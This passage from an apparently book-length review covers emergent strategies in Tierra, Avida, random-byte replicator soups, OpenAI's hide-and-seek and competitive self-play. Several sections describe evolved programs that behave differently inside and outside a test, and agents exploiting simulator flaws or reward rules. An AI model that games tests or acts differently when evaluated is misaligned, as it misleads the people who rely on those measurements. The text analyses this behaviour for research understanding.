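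The false sorting repair would have failed the first time anyone used it on a real list. Ofria's organisms were harder to catch because they behaved differently inside and outside the test. They appeared not to replicate at all in the first test, which was a clue, but Ofria noticed the problem because replication rates rose in the main population.

Changing a test's inputs is sometimes enough to stop evolved agents from exploiting it. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were safe to eat. The program always alternated food and poison, and some networks scored well by ignoring the objects and reversing their last result. Randomising the order solved this by removing the pattern they relied on. Randomising Ofria's inputs also removed a pattern, but his system still judged each mutant on a single trial, which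 an organism could pass by luck.

### Selection and the language of deception

Lehman and colleagues write that Ofria's organisms were in effect "playing dead" in front of a predator, and Discover describes digital organisms "outwitting" him. These descriptions convey the result quickly but suggest more than the experiment showed. Deceiving someone ordinarily means trying to make them believe something false. The organisms received numbers and executed instructions, and nothing in the account suggests that they represented Ofria, his test or what he would conclude from it.

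Selection alone accounts for the result. Mutation produced organisms that responded to the inputs in different ways. The test removed those it measured as faster, and the organisms that remained included some whose speed it had failed to measure. Over many generations, this produces behaviour that looks aimed at the test. "Recognise" here means only that some inputs stopped the copying and others did not.

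In a weaker sense, the organisms did mislead Ofria. Their behaviour produced a false measurement, and they survived because the measurement was false. This sense requires no intention, since it describes only what a behaviour does and why it spread. Ofria's organisms could adjust to a changed test only through new mutations and the elimination of those that failed, whereas an agent with a model of its observer might adjust as soon as it learned of the change.

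## Self-replicating programs that evolve without a set goal

Tierra, Avida's predecessor, did not reward calculations or score programs in any other way. Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wrote one 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and let it multiply. Within a few million executed instructions, shorter programs usually appeared that had lost their copying code and reproduced by running a neighbour's instead.

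### One program in a shared memory

Tierra simulates a computer whose memory holds 60,000 instructions. All the programs share this memory, but each has its own virtual processor, and the processors take short turns. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, compares the memory to living space and processor time to energy. A program can write only to its own block of memory and to a second block that it reserves for its offspring, but it can read and run any other program's code.

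Tierra's programs mark places in their code with templates, whereas ordinary machine code jumps to a numbered address. Templates are short patterns made from two do-nothing instructions, written here as 0 and 1. A jump instruction carries a pattern such as 0011. The system searches outwards for the nearest opposite pattern, here 1100, and the processor continues from there. The search usually covers 200 to 400 instructions, enough to reach a few neighbouring programs. Ray took the idea from proteins, which bind where their surfaces fit.

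To reproduce, the ancestor finds the templates at its start (1111) and end (1110) and subtracts their positions to get its length. It reserves that much memory and calls its copying procedure, which begins with the template 1100 and copies one instruction at a time. It then splits off the copy, which gets its own processor.

The system deliberately introduces copying errors by flipping one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so one copy of the ancestor in about 12 to 31 contains such an error. It also flips bits at random throughout the memory, and instructions occasionally give slightly wrong results. Once the memory is 80 per cent full, which takes about 375 copies of the ancestor, a routine that Ray called the reaper starts removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and programs that cause errors move up, so the reaper mostly removes old and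 faulty programs.

### Parasites and their successors

Ray gives these lengths for programs that appeared in Tierra:

| Program | Instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Runs its own copying code |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying code |
| Resistant host | 79 | Runs its own code; the 45-instruction parasite dies out beside it |
| Evading parasite | 51 | Runs a neighbour's code and can persist beside a resistant host |
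| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Runs its own code and takes over the processors of parasites |
| Social program | 61 | Needs a similar program just before it in memory |
| Cheater | 27 | Takes over processors that pass between social programs |

A single flipped bit can start a line of parasites. It changes the template at the start of the copying procedure from 1100 to 1110, the template that also marks the end of the program. The mutant therefore measures its length as 45 instructions and copies only those, so its offspring lack the copying procedure.

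When the 45-instruction parasite calls the procedure marked 1100, the search finds no match in its own code and continues into its neighbours'. If one of them has a copying procedure within range, the parasite's processor goes there and runs it. The processor still holds the parasite's position and length, so the host's code copies the parasite. A return instruction then sends the processor back to the parasite's code. The host's own processor carries on as before, but the parasite competes with the host for space and has less to copy. Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that copying takes ten processor steps per instruction, which makes 800 steps for the ancestor and 450 for the parasite.

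Parasites still depend on their hosts. When hosts become scarce, most parasites have no copying code within range. Their calls fail, the errors move them up the queue, and the reaper removes them. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles.

Some 79-instruction programs were resistant to parasites. When Ray placed a parasite between two of them, it reproduced at first and then died out, whereas beside the ancestor it persisted indefinitely. Resistant programs sometimes dominated for long periods, until a 51-instruction parasite overcame their resistance. This parasite had seven instructions where the 45-instruction parasite had one, and 14 other 51-instruction parasites failed the same test. These experiments show that resistance evolved, but not how it worked.

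When a parasite's processor runs the hyper-parasite's copying procedure, the procedure ends by jumping to the hyper-parasite's own reproduction code instead of returning to the parasite. That code measures the hyper-parasite again and overwrites the position and length stored in the processor with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of closely related programs.

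Among these relatives, programs evolved that could reproduce only in groups. To measure itself again, a 61-instruction program jumps to a template at the end of its code, but the search can find the same template at the end of the preceding program in memory. The processor then runs off the end of that program and into the start of the one that needs measuring. Ray suggests that this method spread because it allowed shorter programs, partly by cutting the templates from four instructions to three. A 27-instruction program lying between two of these programs could then intercept the processor and load its own position and length.

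These are emergent strategies, since Ray neither programmed nor rewarded them. He told the University of Delaware's Messenger, "I had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types". But he had decided that programs could run each other's code, and that a search for a template could cross from one program into another. The 45-instruction parasite couldn't have reproduced without those two rules. Tierra therefore shows that selection can produce varied strategies from a few permissive rules, but it provides little evidence about systems whose programs can't reach each other's code.

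### Replicators from random bytes

Tierra and Avida both start with a self-copying program that a person wrote. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Its main language was a version of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. In this version, only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. They move two markers along a tape, copy a byte from one marker to the other, increase or decrease a byte by one, and form loops.

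In each epoch, the system pairs programs at random, joins each pair into a 128-byte tape and runs the tape from the left until execution ends or reaches a limit. It then cuts the tape in half and returns both halves to the population, or soup. Code and data share the tape, so a running program can rewrite itself and its partner. The number of programs never changes, but if one program copies itself over its partner, the pair returns as two copies of that program. No rule rewards copying, but the new copy can overwrite other programs in later pairings.

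To detect when replicators had taken over, the team defined a measure called high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = Shannon entropy per byte − K / n

The first term measures how varied the bytes are, ignoring their order. K is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the whole soup, and n is the number of bytes. No method can compute K exactly, so the team used the soup's compressed size instead. Random bytes have an entropy of 8 bits each and don't compress, so their score is 8 − 8 = 0. A soup of zeros also scores 0, because it has no variety. If the soup consists of copies of one program with 64 different bytes, the entropy is 6 bits per byte and the soup compresses to almost nothing, so the score is close to 6. The team used a score of at least 1 as a sign of the transition.

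They ran each of these versions 1,000 times:

| Starting soup | Mutation | Epochs | Runs with a transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random, with a fixed sequence of pairings | No | 16,000 | About 50% |
| Random | Yes | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random, plus one hand-written replicator | Yes | 128 | 22% |

The short runs test whether replicators were present by chance at the start. Only 22 per cent of hand-written replicators took over within 128 epochs, so the 0.3 per cent could be an undercount. If replicators present by chance were equally likely to take over, about 14 of the 1,000 random soups would have contained one, far fewer than the 400 that eventually made the transition.

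Mutation was not necessary either. With no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings, programs changed after the random start only by rewriting themselves and each other, and about half the soups still made the transition. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues were surprised that this version did better than the standard one. In a single run, they tagged every byte with its origin and traced the first replicator to about epoch 2,355.

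Whether the transition happened depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, a single byte could copy itself, and almost every run made the transition within 1,000 epochs. The team never saw a transition in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, although a hand-written replicator spread quickly once they added it. Their shortest SUBLEQ replicator was 60 bytes long. A modified version of the language allowed a 25-byte replicator, but none emerged on its own there either. Replicator length seems to be part of the explanation, but the team had no general theory of which languages would produce replicators.

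### Copying and calculating in 32 bytes

A replicator that fills its whole tape has no room for code that does anything else. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (July 2026) tested whether self-copying and useful calculation could evolve together from random bytes. They used machine code for the Z80, a real microprocessor. The earlier study had also found replicators in Z80 code, which has no instruction for multiplication.

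The soup held 524,288 programs of 32 bytes, divided equally among 32 niches. Each niche had its own polynomial to calculate, such as n² + n. Before a program could interact with a partner, the system tested it on three inputs from 0 to 15. A program that failed had a 30 per cent chance of interacting. One that passed had a chance of

p = 1 − 0.3 × k / 512

where k is the average number of steps it ran, up to a limit of 512. A program that used every step had a 70 per cent chance, and one that stopped after 64 had a 96 per cent chance. Most partners came from the same niche, but 5 per cent came from anywhere in the soup.

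This restores a goal, but the reward doesn't speed up copying as it does in Avida. A correct answer only gives a program more chances to interact, which don't help it unless it can copy itself.

Over a million epochs, copying and calculation consistently evolved together. The first successful replicators copied two bytes at a time with a long chain of instructions that filled the tape. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. More compact replicators then took over, using LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. One working version needs only four bytes, which leaves 28 for calculation, and the number of solved tasks rose after it spread.

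The compact replicators also took over in a control without tasks, because they survived mutation better, but more slowly. Every selected pair interacted in that control, so more frequent interactions can't explain the faster takeover with tasks. When Cicala and colleagues disabled LDIR and two related instructions, a more complicated copying loop evolved. This loop took over consistently with tasks, but without them it still hadn't fully taken over after ten million epochs.

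The penalty for running time led many programs to evolve to halt as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, some halted only during the test. The system placed the test input in a particular register, a small store inside the processor, and set that register to zero during interactions. These programs halted only if the register was not zero, which saved steps in the test and still left them time to copy themselves afterwards. Like Ofria's organisms in Avida, they behaved differently inside and outside a test, but they still had to calculate correctly to benefit.

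Without exchange between niches, no niche solved any polynomials beyond linear ones. When the team gave all 524,288 programs, 32 times as many as in one niche, the same task, the programs solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks. Solutions to easier tasks apparently served as starting points for harder ones, but the best order wasn't obvious. A training sequence based on a common line of descent, which began with 2n, n² + n and 2n² + n, worked markedly better on quadratic and cubic tasks than one that began with n, n² and n³.

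Programs that had to evolve their own copying were no better at solving tasks. When the system did the copying instead, programs had all 32 bytes free for calculation and solved more of the harder tasks. However, self-copying programs reached the same solutions from a wider range of earlier niches. The lineage records show the last solved niche that passed material to a program, but the useful code may have come from elsewhere.

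### Does the novelty run out?

Critics often say that Tierra and similar systems produce a burst of new strategies and then stagnate. In 1997, Mark Bedau and colleagues studied Evita, a system similar to Tierra, and concluded that such systems lacked the signs of open-ended evolution found in nature. Russell Standish later measured the complexity of Tierra's programs and found no growth.

Some of Ray's results support the complaint. When selection favoured short programs, they shrank to a minimum length and stayed there. That length was 22 instructions in one run and 27 or 30 in others, though the runs differed only in their seed. The 22-instruction program copied itself in 146 steps, compared with the ancestor's 839. The longer programs were evidently stuck, since a shorter solution existed, but even the shortest had little left to gain by shrinking.

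Ray's answer is that other organisms keep changing what counts as an advantage. Evita is a weak test of this claim because it had no parasites and little interaction between organisms. In one Tierra experiment, Ray had 20 kinds of host compete until only eight remained. When he repeated the run with a parasite, 16 kinds survived, including the parasite. But he had switched off mutation, so the experiment shows only that a parasite can preserve variety and leaves open whether it leads to continual invention.

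A plateau that looks permanent can also end if the run is long enough. When selection favoured neither short nor long programs, program lengths stayed in the eighties for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to about 400 to 800 within one or two million. None of the populations that made this jump settled at substantially longer or shorter lengths. In another run, after 15 billion instructions, Ray found a program that copied three instructions on each pass through its loop, a shortcut that human programmers also use.

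In *Hash Chemistry*, Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) look for continuing novelty by enlarging the range of possible forms. In the main version of their model, patterns of coloured cells compete on a grid. A hash function gives each pattern a fixed but effectively arbitrary score, unrelated to any task. When two patterns compete, the one with the higher score copies itself, with errors, into the other's place. With 1,000 types of cell, there are a million ways to fill a two-cell shape and a billion ways to fill a three-cell one, so larger patterns always offer more possibilities.

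A high score does not guarantee survival. The average score rose at first, then fell as patterns became crowded and interfered with each other. When contests took place across the whole grid and each pattern had a separate score, one type usually dominated. Horiguchi and Sayama tried 60 combinations of contest distance and scoring method, with 30 runs of each. A moderate limit on distance helped larger patterns evolve. The number of different patterns was highest when about 40 per cent of contests used a score that depended on both opponents. When every contest used such a score, patterns stayed small, because beating one opponent gave a pattern no general advantage against others.

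On much larger grids, the model could switch abruptly to runaway growth, in which very large patterns took over. Horiguchi and Sayama attribute this partly to how the model picks competitors. It selects occupied cells at random, so a pattern of 100 cells is 100 times as likely to enter a contest as a single cell. Patterns can therefore grow because of this sampling rule, without any new way of competing. A larger pattern also doesn't have to be more complex in the sense that Avida's EQU programs were, since a hash function can give a high score to a pattern whose parts do nothing together.

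## Hide-and-seek and its six rounds of strategy

In Tierra, hosts and parasites adapted to each other through mutation and selection. OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment produced a similar series of moves and countermoves, but with neural networks that learned from reward. Baker and colleagues counted six rounds of strategy, in which the players learned to build forts, climb into them with ramps and eventually ride on boxes.

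### The rules of the game

Each game has one to three hiders and one to three seekers. The floor has three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and fixed walls and rooms in random places. The players are simulated spheres. At every step a player can push itself across the floor, turn, grab the nearest object within reach in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

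A game, or episode, lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody earns a reward. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider receives +1 if the whole team is hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite, and neither team is rewarded for what it does with boxes or ramps. Each hider therefore earns 144 if the whole team stays hidden throughout, and zero if seekers can see at least one hider in half of those steps.

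A player that leaves an 18-metre square receives a reward of −10. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first versions of the game had no boundary. The hiders grabbed a wall and ran backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers, and they always won because of their head start. OpenAI's researchers then added the penalty and walls around the play area.

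The simulator gives each player the positions, velocities and sizes of whatever is in its line of sight within a 135-degree cone, along with 30 distance readings from all around it, but no images. One network controls every player on both teams, but each player acts only on its own observations and memory. When Baker and colleagues gave each player a separate network, all six strategies still appeared, but training needed more episodes.

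The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, was already standard. It limits how much one update can improve the training objective by changing the policy. If an action with a probability of 10 per cent turned out well, raising its probability above 12 per cent improves the objective no further. The discount factor was 0.998, so a reward 96 steps away still counts for 0.998⁹⁶, or about 83 per cent of its value. A hider can therefore benefit from moving a box at the start, long before the seekers begin to search.

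### From running to surfing

| Stage | Strategy | Team | Episodes before it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running and chasing | Both | Early in training |
| 2 | Fort building | Hiders | About 25 million |
| 3 | Ramp use | Seekers | About 100 million |
| 4 | Ramp defence | Hiders | About 110 million |
| 5 | Box surfing | Seekers | About 380 million |
| 6 | Surf defence | Hiders | After box surfing |

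Agents learn to run and chase first because these actions affect the reward immediately. When a hider slips behind a wall, for example, the reward changes at the next step. But as the seekers get better at chasing, running keeps the whole team out of sight less often, and a loose box is poor cover because a seeker can drag it away. Hiders can solve both problems by building a closed shelter of locked boxes.

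The hiders build a shelter during the preparation time by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. They often divide the work, each bringing its own box. Chasing is now almost useless to the seekers, who lose a point at every step while the hiders sit inside. Ramps had little use while the hiders ran around in the open, but they now offer a way over the walls.

Seekers learned to drag a ramp to the fort, climb it and jump in. This gave the hiders a reason to use some of their preparation time on the ramps, and within another ten million episodes they were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. They probably learned this quickly because they could already drag and lock boxes. In a simpler version of the game, with a single room in one corner, players could lock boxes but not ramps, and the hiders instead pulled the ramp into the room with them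 before blocking the doors.

Baker and colleagues expected ramp defence to be the last stage, since the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But after another 270 million episodes, the seekers had learned to take a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the fort. In its post about the experiment, OpenAI wrote that the agents found strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

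Box surfing works because the simulation's movement action applies a force directly to the agent, whether or not it is touching the ground. When an agent standing on a box grabs it, the box is bound to the agent, so the same force moves both. A person standing on a crate can't slide it across the floor by pushing themselves forward, because their feet push the crate back equally hard.

This follows from a rule that the designers chose, although Dharna and colleagues call it a bug in the physics simulator. A shorter time step, which reduces the kind of error that Sims's swimmers exploited, would not prevent it. The hiders did find a flaw in how the simulator handled contact. By pushing a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, they could force it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

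Once seekers could surf, any unlocked box was a threat, so the hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building their shelter. This only partly solved the problem, and the hiders' reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. Baker and colleagues take this as evidence that larger teams divide the work, but each member of a three-hider team locked fewer than half as many boxes as a lone hider.

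The researchers identified the stages partly by tracking how far the players moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked, in three runs with different seeds. Reward alone would have been a poor guide because one team's gain is the other's loss. If both teams improve equally, neither team's reward changes.

### What the progression depended on

The standard set-up, with a network of 1.6 million parameters, took 132.3 million episodes (31.7 billion steps) and 34 hours to reach ramp defence. That episode count is somewhat higher than the 110 million in the account of the stages, so the counts there are approximate.

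Each update to the network used a batch of 64,000 fragments of play, each ten steps long. Halving the batch size made training take longer but required only slightly more episodes. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000 fragments, the agents never reached ramp defence within the allowed episodes. A small batch gives a noisier estimate of which actions helped, and this may matter most when a useful sequence, such as dragging a ramp to a fort and climbing it, is still rare.

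During training, the critic, but not the policy, had access to the whole state of the game, including objects and players that the agent couldn't see. When Baker and colleagues limited the critic to what the agent could see, the agents never got past ramp use with the same amount of computing.

The published settings suggest a reason. The algorithm judges an action by adding up the critic's prediction errors at that step and later ones, and it reduces the weight of each later error by a factor of 0.95 per step on top of the discount. An error 96 steps later has a weight of

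(0.998 × 0.95)⁹⁶ ≈ 0.006

or 0.6 per cent. A hider that locks a ramp early in the preparation phase therefore gets almost no direct credit when the seekers later fail to get in. It gets credit mainly if the critic raises its prediction as soon as the hider locks the ramp. A critic that can't see where the other ramp is, or what the rest of the team has built, will find that harder. The paper doesn't offer this explanation, but it fits the result.

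The researchers also removed random variation from the game step by step, keeping the batch size the same:

| Players per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 2 |
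| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

In the two-stage versions with random starting positions, the hiders didn't build forts at all. They ran away and carried boxes as shields.

Baker and colleagues conclude that randomisation helps new strategies emerge, even though it gives the agents a wider range of situations to learn. The table supports the narrower conclusion that agents reached six stages in every version with walls, including one with a single player on each side and a fixed set of boxes, and in no version without them. But removing the walls also removes ready-made sides for a fort. Keeping the walls in the same place in every episode would separate the effect of randomisation from the effect of having walls. The single-room version comes closest to this, since only its doors changed position, and its agents still got as far as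 ramp defence.

Changing the minimum number of elongated boxes, or giving each player its own lock instead of one shared by the team, could also greatly increase the amount of training needed.

Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, reproduced the progression as far as ramp defence with the same game, network and algorithm settings. Their training system was up to five times as fast as OpenAI's. The result shows that the first four stages don't depend on OpenAI's private training software, though the replication wasn't fully independent because Yi Wu worked on both studies. When Mei's team doubled the size of the play area, the agents needed almost twice as long to learn ramp defence with the same computing power.

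*Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (Kamal, Niazi and Afzal, 2023) is a smaller study and much weaker evidence. It used flying agents, and its fort building wasn't an emergent strategy because it rewarded hiders for blocking doors and windows. The paper reports that its hiders learned to build shelters in 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million in OpenAI's experiment. But OpenAI's figure counts episodes of 240 steps each, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

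### Curiosity in place of opponents

Agents can also learn without opponents or an assigned task if the training program rewards them for finding something new. Baker and colleagues tested this kind of curiosity with a reward of

0.1 / √N

where N is the number of times the agent has reached the current state. The first visit earns 0.1 and the hundredth earns 0.01.

The results depended on what counted as a state. The agent moved around and shifted boxes a great deal when the state consisted only of the boxes' positions on the floor, but it moved them much less when the researchers added the boxes' rotation and velocity or used everything the agents could observe. The program sorted each number into 30 ranges, so two coordinates give 30² = 900 combinations and six numbers give 729 million. With so many combinations, almost every state is new, and an agent can earn rewards without doing anything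 interesting. A second method rewarded the agent when a network failed to predict the output of another, fixed network, which tends to happen in unfamiliar states. This method did slightly better than counting when both used the full observations.

Baker and colleagues argue that competition is likely to scale better to complex worlds because researchers don't have to specify which features are worth exploring. But they had to design a game in which walls, locks and ramps were useful, and small changes to the design had large effects. Their comparison with curious agents also used movement as a rough measure of meaningful behaviour, which would score a box pushed around at random higher than one locked in a doorway. The claim that competition led to more human-like skills rests mainly on watching the agents. OpenAI reports that the curious agents moved objects around with no apparent purpose,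 while the hiders built shelters.

### Five tests of what the agents had learned

A hider that drags a box into a doorway is using a tool by Beck's definition. To test whether it had also learned something general about boxes, Baker and colleagues gave the trained network five new single-agent tasks and compared it with a network that started from random values and one that had trained on curiosity alone.

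| Test | Task | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Predict how many of six boxes moved left or right before disappearing behind walls | Slightly worse than curiosity training |
| Lock and return | Find a box in a set of six rooms, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both |
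| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Surround a cylinder with boxes | Same final score as starting from random values, but slightly slower |

Building shelters was the hiders' central skill, yet it gave them no advantage in the shelter test, where the object to protect was a cylinder. According to OpenAI, the agent could move objects precisely enough to build a shelter in hide-and-seek but couldn't use this skill in other contexts after a small amount of further training.

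The researchers also tested networks saved at each of the six stages. On the lock-and-return task, performance improved from stage to stage, and the final network did 20 per cent better than the first. Object counting was best at the first stage and then got worse. The stage made little difference on the two construction tasks, where a network that had learned only to run and chase did about as well as one that had learned to build forts and lock ramps.

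Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were entangled, so the network had not learned to move a box as a separate ability it could apply elsewhere. They think the three modest successes came from reusing its representations of objects and rooms, while the other two tests required reusing whole skills.

The test method may also have hidden some of what the agents knew. Before each test, the researchers replaced the network's final layer, which turns its internal representation into actions, with random values, so the agents had to relearn any skill that depended on that layer. The results show that little of what the agents knew about boxes was easy to reuse, but they don't prove that the agents had no general knowledge of boxes.

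Within the game, the agents coped better with change. Without further training, the hiders' reward fell only gradually when the researchers raised the number of hiders from at most three to four, five or six, or the number of ramps from two to three or four. Extra boxes made even less difference. The agents had learned skills that worked across many versions of hide-and-seek, but not a general ability to use tools.

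### Food, forts and trapped seekers

Baker and colleagues also changed the game to see whether the hiders would build different things. In one version the hiders could eat food pellets in the middle of the room, but only while the whole team was out of sight. They learned to build their fort around the food. In another version, each pellet disappeared when a hider reached it and a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square, so the fort had to enclose the whole square.

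Whether the hiders learned to enclose the square depended on its size. When its sides were a sixth of the room's width, they learned to enclose it after about 15 billion samples of experience. When the sides were a fifth, they needed about 45 billion. When the sides were a quarter, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. The largest square covered about 6 per cent of the floor, compared with about 3 per cent for the smallest.

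A third version dropped hiding. Two seekers collected food while three hiders tried to stop them, and the teams competed only over the food. Each pellet gave the seekers +3 and the hiders −3. The room contained seven long boxes and 50 pellets, with the pellets scattered over a central square two-thirds as wide as the room. The seekers couldn't move for the first 100 of the 200 steps, and the hiders couldn't move for the last 60. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort over as much of the food as possible.

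After about 70 billion samples, the hiders had learned to fence in the seekers instead. During the preparation phase, two hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner. The third followed at a distance, then blocked the corner with a box once its teammates were out of the way. The hiders even used two boxes to make the trap more secure.

The geometry helps explain this behaviour. The food covered about 44 per cent of the floor, far more than seven boxes could easily enclose, whereas two seekers in a corner take up little space and the room already provides two of the walls. The rules also let hiders push seekers who couldn't resist. Baker and colleagues write that the behaviour was "completely surprising" to them, but it kept the seekers away from the food, which is what the hiders were rewarded for.

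Small changes to the penalties affected how the hiders did this. In the standard version, hiders lost a point for standing too close to the walls after the preparation phase. Without that penalty, they learned the trap in half as many samples, and one hider stayed inside with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the game, learning took twice as long. The hiders then stayed near the centre and used a long box both to push the seekers into the corner and to form part of the trap.

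### A pretrained model plays the game

Since 2019, researchers have begun building many agents from large pretrained models instead of untrained networks. In *AgentGarten*, Chi, Miao and colleagues (2026) returned to hide-and-seek with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which already had broad knowledge of objects, tools and space.

This game has one hider and one seeker, who take turns. The hider prepares the scene before the seeker's turn. Each sees only first-person images, which a neural network generates from the shapes in the underlying simulation. The model acts by writing a short Python program that moves the player or handles an object, and then looks at the result.

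The model's weights don't change between games. Instead, each role has a playbook of short notes, each of which gives one lesson and may include code. Both playbooks start empty. After every round of five games, the model reviews its programs and the images it was allowed to see, works out what went wrong, and adds notes that it can read in the next round.

| | 2019 experiment | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
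| Players | 1–3 on each team | One hider, then one seeker |
| Starting point | Random network | Pretrained model |
| Observations | Positions, velocities and sizes | First-person images |
| Actions | Small pushes and turns, grabbing, locking | Short programs |
| What practice changes | The network's weights | Written playbooks |
| First shelters | About 25 million episodes | By round 4, within 20 games |
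| First use of ramps | About 100 million episodes | By round 10, within 50 games |

In one game, the hider blocked an entrance with a movable panel. In another, the seeker carried a ramp to an inner wall and climbed over it. When one jump fell short, the seeker moved the ramp closer and tried again. These strategies correspond to the second and third stages of the original experiment. Chi and colleagues describe no equivalent of ramp defence or box surfing.

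The 2019 agents' 25 million episodes and GPT-6 Astra's 20 games measure different kinds of learning, so the ratio between them, more than a million to one, is not a fair measure of the gain. The 2019 agents started with random movements and had to discover that boxes can block a path and ramps can lead over a wall. GPT-6 Astra had learned a great deal about such things from text and images before its first game, and the count of 20 games excludes that training. Its training data may also have included descriptions of the original experiment, which had been public for seven years. Its main remaining problem was to turn an idea into accurate movements, using only what it could see.

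Chi and colleagues make much the same point, and say that the numbers are not a direct ratio of sample efficiency. Their abstract is less careful and compares "just 4 rounds" with millions for conventional reinforcement learning. Their task was harder in that the model had to interpret images, while the 2019 agents received exact positions. It was easier in that a program can carry out a whole series of movements, and a lone hider has no teammates to coordinate with.

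The two studies also define milestones differently. OpenAI's researchers identified stages from changes in the players' typical behaviour over many episodes and three training runs. The 2026 study describes when strategies appeared in one recorded run, but does not report how often they worked afterwards. Building a shelter once is much easier than learning a policy that builds one reliably in random surroundings.

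It is also unclear how much the playbooks contributed. The model might have built a shelter by round 4 because it had more attempts. Running the same number of games with the playbooks erased after each round would test this, but Chi and colleagues don't report such a comparison. They also used playbooks in four other simulated worlds, for four rounds each. Two cars that had to pass on a one-lane bridge cut their time from 71 seconds to 41, improving in every round. A wheel loader moving rocks in a quarry scored 30, 0, 30 and then 90.9 out of 100. With only one episode per round, the final jump could reflect a useful note in the playbook or a lucky attempt.

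## Competitive self-play and the opponents that defeat it

Before the hide-and-seek experiments, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used competition to train simulated wrestlers, capture-the-flag players and footballers. These agents also learned tactics that nobody rewarded directly. But agents trained this way, including some that play far better than any human, have since lost to opponents that play badly by ordinary standards.

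### Wrestlers and goalkeepers

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained humanoids and four-legged "ants" in one-on-one contests. A sumo wrestler won by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of a round ring. The winner received a reward of +1000 and the loser −1000. Both wrestlers received −1000 for a draw, so stalling was no better than losing. In a penalty shoot-out, the player that scored or saved received +1000 and its opponent −1000. The goalkeeper received another 500 for a save if it had touched the ball, and 500 more if it was still standing at the end.

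A humanoid that moves at random falls over long before it can win. The agents therefore also received a reward at every step for basics such as staying upright, and this reward fell gradually to zero over the first 10 to 15 per cent of training.

Some humanoid wrestlers learned to take a stable stance and headbutt their opponents. In another run, one wrestler charged and the other stepped aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers darted left and right near the ball before shooting, apparently to mislead the goalkeeper. Training did not reward any of these moves directly, though it did reward the goalkeeper for touching the ball.

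The evidence for these tactics comes mostly from watching the agents, but one control experiment supports the claim that competition produced them. When the early reward continued throughout training, the wrestlers only learned to stand and move towards the centre of the ring, and the kicker carried the ball to the goal instead of kicking it. These agents lost clearly to agents trained in the standard way.

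Bansal and colleagues also exposed a sumo agent to simulated wind. In the weakest wind, it stayed upright for an average of 372 steps, compared with 179 for an agent that had only learned to walk. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95. Opponents had shoved the sumo agent throughout its training, so the test shows that its balance carried over to a new situation, but not that its tactics did.

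### Capture the flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a version of the video game *Quake III Arena* in which two teams of two try to carry the opposing team's flag back to their own base. Players can tag opponents to send them back to their own base. The agents saw only the screen image and the game's points, and each game had a new map.

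Agents trained by self-play learned nothing when rewarded only for the final result, because one win or loss after five minutes gives little information about thousands of actions. The researchers therefore trained 30 agents together and gave each its own internal rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag. The agents learned from these rewards, while a slower evolutionary process replaced weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones, including their internal rewards. The reward for picking up the flag was large early in training but later shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled.

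Jaderberg and colleagues looked for tactics by cutting the games into two-second pieces and using a program to sort them into 32 groups. In one group, agents waited in the opponents' base for its flag to reappear. Following a teammate became common midway through training and then almost disappeared, while defending the home base was most common near the end. These counts are better evidence than a few selected videos, although people still had to interpret the groups.

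In a tournament with 40 experienced human players, a pair of humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than a pair of agents. The agents reacted faster than the humans (258 milliseconds against 559) and tagged more accurately (80 per cent against 48). But they still won more often than humans when the researchers reduced their accuracy to a human level, so aim explained only part of their advantage.

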